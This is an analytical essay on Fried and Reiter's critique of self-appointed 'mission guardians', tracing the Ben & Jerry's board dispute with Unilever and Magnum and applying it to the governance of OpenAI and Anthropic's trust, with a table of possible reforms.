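### Fried and Reiter's argument

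The dispute arises because OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from investors who want a return, but people whom those investors did not choose decide how much of that return to give up for the company's mission. They do so directly at OpenAI and through directors they appoint at Anthropic. Fried and Reiter call these people "self-appointed mission guardians" because they pick their own successors.

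The next premise is that nobody can hold the guardians to account. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". A company can tie its managers' pay to profit, but it can't tie the guardians' pay to how much they benefit humanity, because nobody agrees on how to measure that. Investors can't vote the guardians out either.

Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little and let profit override the mission. Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much. People who answer to nobody can take large risks with other people's money and misjudge what their mission requires. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians both hurt investors and set back the mission. They call the chance of this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream maker where they think it first happened.

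They warn investors to be careful, and predict that few companies will adopt a guardian arrangement unless investors can end it. They don't claim that guardians always fail, or that society would be better off without them at OpenAI. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

### The board that Unilever accepted

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and took it public in 1984. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board to get the deal.

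The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them, including one held by the chief executive. The other nine belonged to "Class I" directors, who elected one another, and only a majority of them could remove a Class I director. Unilever owned all the shares but had no vote on those nine seats.

The board's powers were narrow. Unilever controlled finance and operations and chose the chief executive, who controlled the staff. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and for the "essential integrity" of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that most directors reasonably thought would damage the brand. It also decided how to divide the company's charitable donations, some of which went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

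For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. According to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The board objected that this would violate the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open.

### The 2021 decision and what followed

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold it beyond Israel's 1967 borders, including in settlements in the occupied West Bank. Around 2014, activists began pressing Ben & Jerry's board to stop those sales, and in July 2020 the board told managers to plan for ending them. This was difficult because Israeli law bars a company that sells in Israel from refusing to sell in the settlements.

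On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the occupied territory and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired in late 2022. The company also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that sentence to the announcement against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

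More than thirty American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone sold $111 million of stock. Zinger sued, as did some of Unilever's shareholders. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor, told the company's chief executive to end the boycott and joined Unilever's board the following year. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value over a very short period in July 2021.

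In June 2022 Unilever settled with Avi Zinger, the Israeli licensee of Ben & Jerry's, by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic brand names. The settlement allowed sales in the settlements to continue without the consent of the Ben & Jerry's board, which had tried to end them.

The board sued Unilever a week later and settled that December. Unilever agreed to buy ingredients from Palestinian almond farmers and to make two payments of $2.5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, and Unilever could reject her choices only on reasonable grounds. When Mittal chose two groups that supported boycotting Israel, Unilever rejected them, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable.

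Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever again in November 2024, alleging that it had withheld money and blocked the board's statements about Gaza. The board later added a complaint about statements on Donald Trump. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, and accused the trustees of resisting an audit.

In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice-cream brands into a new listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit Class I directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining Class I directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left only the two directors the owner had appointed.

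On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He held that the merger agreement gave neither the Class I directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names. Castel acknowledged that the board's powers were "in tension with" the limits on its right to sue (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

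Mittal is suing both companies for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026) reports that Cohen has accused Magnum of destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising Trump, while Magnum says the brand is still a "bold voice for social justice". Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the dispute is about whether the company will "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

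### How much one ice-cream company shows

The board caused Unilever a lot of trouble, but the $10 billion figure is weak evidence of what it cost investors. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement. A news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes a 6% fall in the shares, worth about $9 billion for a company valued at about $150 billion, to rising commodity prices. They also list the chief executive's departure among the consequences, but the Reuters headline they cite connects it with a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed bid for part of a drug company.

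Zinger was already selling in the settlements and would probably have gone on doing so if the board had done nothing, so it is also an exaggeration to say that the board achieved the opposite of its mission. The board lost the chance to stop him later. In exchange it got a promise of $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years, although the two sides are still in court over whether Unilever paid.

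Ben & Jerry's mission suffered mainly because Unilever could overrule the board. The directors could announce a boycott, but they didn't control the staff or assets needed to carry it out. OpenAI's directors had far more legal power in 2023, but their employees and Microsoft still forced them to back down. Both cases fit the theory that guardians have too little power at least as well as the theory that they have too much. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power.

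OpenAI is an awkward second example, for different reasons. The claim that its directors set back their own mission depends on their having dismissed Sam Altman over safety, but a later outside investigation rejected that explanation. OpenAI's investors had a frightening few days, but the company was worth about ten times as much by March 2026.

Fried and Reiter treat the Class I directors as people whom the owner could not remove, but Magnum got rid of them all by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter answer that it was disputed whether this was legal, and that for more than four years everyone had acted as if the directors were secure in their seats. The August ruling weakens that answer, because Castel refused to let the directors sue on the company's behalf over removals. It doesn't settle whether the new eligibility rules are valid.

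Three companies are too few to give a failure rate, especially when one of them had twenty quiet years before its dispute. But Fried and Reiter also argue, without relying on statistics, that trustees who choose their own successors for decades could change as much as the Ben & Jerry's board did. In 2000, nobody at Unilever could have guessed that the successors of that quiet board would fight the company over the West Bank.

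A vague mission makes this more likely. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which concerned issues like sustainable farming and growth hormones in milk. They also argue that the company's articles required the mission to be "nonpartisan". But the same articles refer to eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities", which the directors could plausibly have thought covered the settlements. Anthropic's trustees have even more room to interpret "the long-term benefit of humanity".

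### Are foundation-owned companies counterexamples?

Many foundations whose boards choose their own successors control successful companies, in Denmark and elsewhere. Fried and Reiter reply that these foundations need profits to carry out their missions. The trust that has about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, for example, exists to pay for a school, so its trustees would breach their duty if they let Hershey's directors neglect profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation likewise needs money for medical research.

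Other possible counterexamples have almost no outside investors to hurt. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the equity and a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. At the clothing company Patagonia, a purpose trust holds all the voting shares and a nonprofit owns the nonvoting shares.

This reply mostly works, but it narrows the argument. Hershey's trustees are as self-appointed as Anthropic's, and investors cannot dismiss them either, so freedom from investors is evidently not enough to cause a disaster. The danger comes from combining that freedom with a mission that conflicts with profit, and that conflict is the reason for having such trustees at an AI company.

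The OpenAI Foundation is somewhere in between, because it owns a large stake and can spend the proceeds on causes its directors like. Fried and Reiter accept that this may make those directors less willing to sacrifice profit.

### Should investors be able to end a trust?

Fried and Reiter call the override vote that Anthropic's stockholders had before the listing a "kill switch". They expect it to work mainly as a threat that deters trustees from doing anything nearly all stockholders would consider unreasonable. If humanity really were at risk, they argue, investors would probably leave the trustees alone, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

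Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, likewise defend the override as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. They intended the rising threshold to address the worry about weak trustees.

Both defences assume that investors can recognise a real danger. A dispute over releasing a model would probably arise when the evidence of danger was uncertain but the lost revenue was clear. The trustees might have seen test results that the company could not share with every stockholder. An 85% threshold would protect trustees considerably in such a case, but a much lower one might leave them afraid to act.

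Fried and Reiter don't really deny this. They say a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little and would "substantially degrade" their ability to protect society. So they disagree with supporters of strong trusts mostly about which mistake is worse. Investors can lose no more than they put in and can spread their money across many companies. People harmed by a dangerous model would have no such protection, which is a good reason to accept some risk to investors.

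Another of Fried and Reiter's arguments doesn't depend on investors. They say that if guardians at one or two companies turn down a dangerous but profitable project, competitors without guardians will take it up. They cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released one at least as good. Their argument is a serious reason not to expect too much from any single board, though it is weaker when one company is well ahead or when a delay gives governments time to act.

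In a summary of their paper, Fried and Reiter predicted that future companies with guardians would copy Anthropic's kill switch. Within months, control of the kill switch had apparently passed from Anthropic's investors to its founders and employees, but investors still bought the company's shares.

### The argument that such directors are too weak

The opposite criticism draws on the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that public companies tend to abandon their social commitments over time, which they called "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to make more money by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution take the money. To make the bid less attractive, directors who want to keep their jobs start polluting first.

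*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in 2025, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had guarded against public shareholders instead of the employees and suppliers who owned equity. Neither company had dispersed public shareholders at the time. A start-up can't afford to pay scarce researchers and computing suppliers entirely in cash, so it gives them equity. Employees on a plain salary and suppliers waiting for payment prefer a stable company, but once they own equity, they gain far more if a risky strategy succeeds. They can also cripple the company by leaving, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do.

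OpenAI's valuation in sales of employees' shares rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, nearly tripling the value of an employee's stake. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

Appointing directors doesn't remove any of this pressure. Trustees also learn most of what they know about the company from its managers. The chapter suggests that OpenAI's board was too far from daily work in 2023 to sense how staff and Microsoft would react. It adds that, according to some studies, foundation-owned companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners", which is difficult for trustees with one-year terms.

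A post summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic of quietly dropping safety commitments, including one to plan for pauses. It urges the company's staff to demand much stronger governance. If the accusation is right, the trust either accepted the changes or could not prevent them.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School also expects the profit motive to prevail. In a December 2023 article that Fried and Reiter quote, he wrote that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much cash. He and Lucian Bebchuk had earlier argued that directors favour shareholders because shareholders appoint them and their pay often depends on the share price. Anthropic's trust changes who appoints the directors, but the company still has to raise money. After Anthropic filed for its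 listing, Tallarita and Frazier discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit (*Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier 2026).

The trust's defenders stress the trustees' independence. When Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic said that the trustees were independent of management and investors and held no equity in the company. This is a good answer to suspicions about the trustees' own motives, but it doesn't address the drift argument, which is about the equity that founders, staff and suppliers hold.

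Both criticisms could be true of the same board. Directors might give way on small matters for years, then suddenly use their greatest power without the information or support they need to make the decision last. Giving them more or less power would not necessarily prevent that.

### Remedies for different faults

Each of the possible remedies deals with a different weakness.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Main difficulty |
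|---|---|---|
| Publish the trust agreement and related contracts | Outsiders can't tell who can overrule the trustees | Shows their powers, not how they use them |
| Give trustees their own staff and budget | They depend on managers for information and money | The company still controls access to its models |
| Set expiry dates | Trustees may change over decades with nobody to correct them | The trust could end when the danger is greatest |
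| Let outsiders nominate trustees | Trustees may choose people like themselves | Somebody has to choose the nominators |
| Let a public official enforce the purpose | Those who can sue have little reason to | Officials may lack time or expertise |
| Link staff equity to safety | Staff gain from risky decisions | Safety is hard to measure |

The easiest reform is to publish the governing documents. Anthropic has now published its trust agreement, and OpenAI could publish the contract that defines its safety committee's powers.

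The Ben & Jerry's case is a strong argument for giving trustees a separate budget. Unilever stopped paying the foundation during a dispute, and in 2022 the Ben & Jerry's board accused Unilever of refusing to pay the Class I directors. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic gives its trust a modest amount for expenses. If a company paid the money years in advance, it would be harder for it to threaten the trustees by withholding funds. The trustees could use the money to hire a few technical staff of their own, who could read the company's safety reports critically and warn the trustees before they made a serious mistake.

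Expiry dates are meant to address the fear that successors will have very different priorities. If a trust ended after ten years unless stockholders renewed it, investors would eventually get a say, but trustees might become timid as the date approached. Limiting each trustee's total years of service would bring in new people without putting the trust at risk. The company would have to set that limit at the start, so that nobody could use it to remove particular directors during a dispute, as Magnum did.

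Outside nomination would help most with independence. A scientific academy or a court could name two of Anthropic's five trustees, which would give the company less chance to discourage an awkward candidate. The change would not satisfy Fried and Reiter, because the trustees still would not answer to investors, but they would no longer be entirely self-appointed.

A public enforcer makes sense because stockholders won't sue trustees for being too lenient. State attorneys general forced OpenAI to change its plans in 2025. But Tallarita has argued that they are usually too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly, and Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the political strength to control OpenAI. Castel's ruling suggests a simpler protection, which is for a company's documents to explicitly allow the trustees, or the directors they choose, to go to court to defend their own powers.

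None of these five measures changes what staff and suppliers stand to gain. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust could judge the results, because a board that had drifted toward profit might be too generous. But such share awards typically pay out after about three years, and some dangers could take much longer to appear.

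The chapter also discusses bonds that a company needn't repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. The company could use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of equity. But it would need investors willing to accept these terms, and the chapter suggests there are probably too few of them to fund an AI developer.

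Reforms at a single company also can't stop its competitors from doing what it refuses to do. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, propose changing corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. A cautious start-up would then be at less of a competitive disadvantage, since other start-ups would have committees asking similar questions. But where founders or investors choose the whole board, they would also choose the committee.
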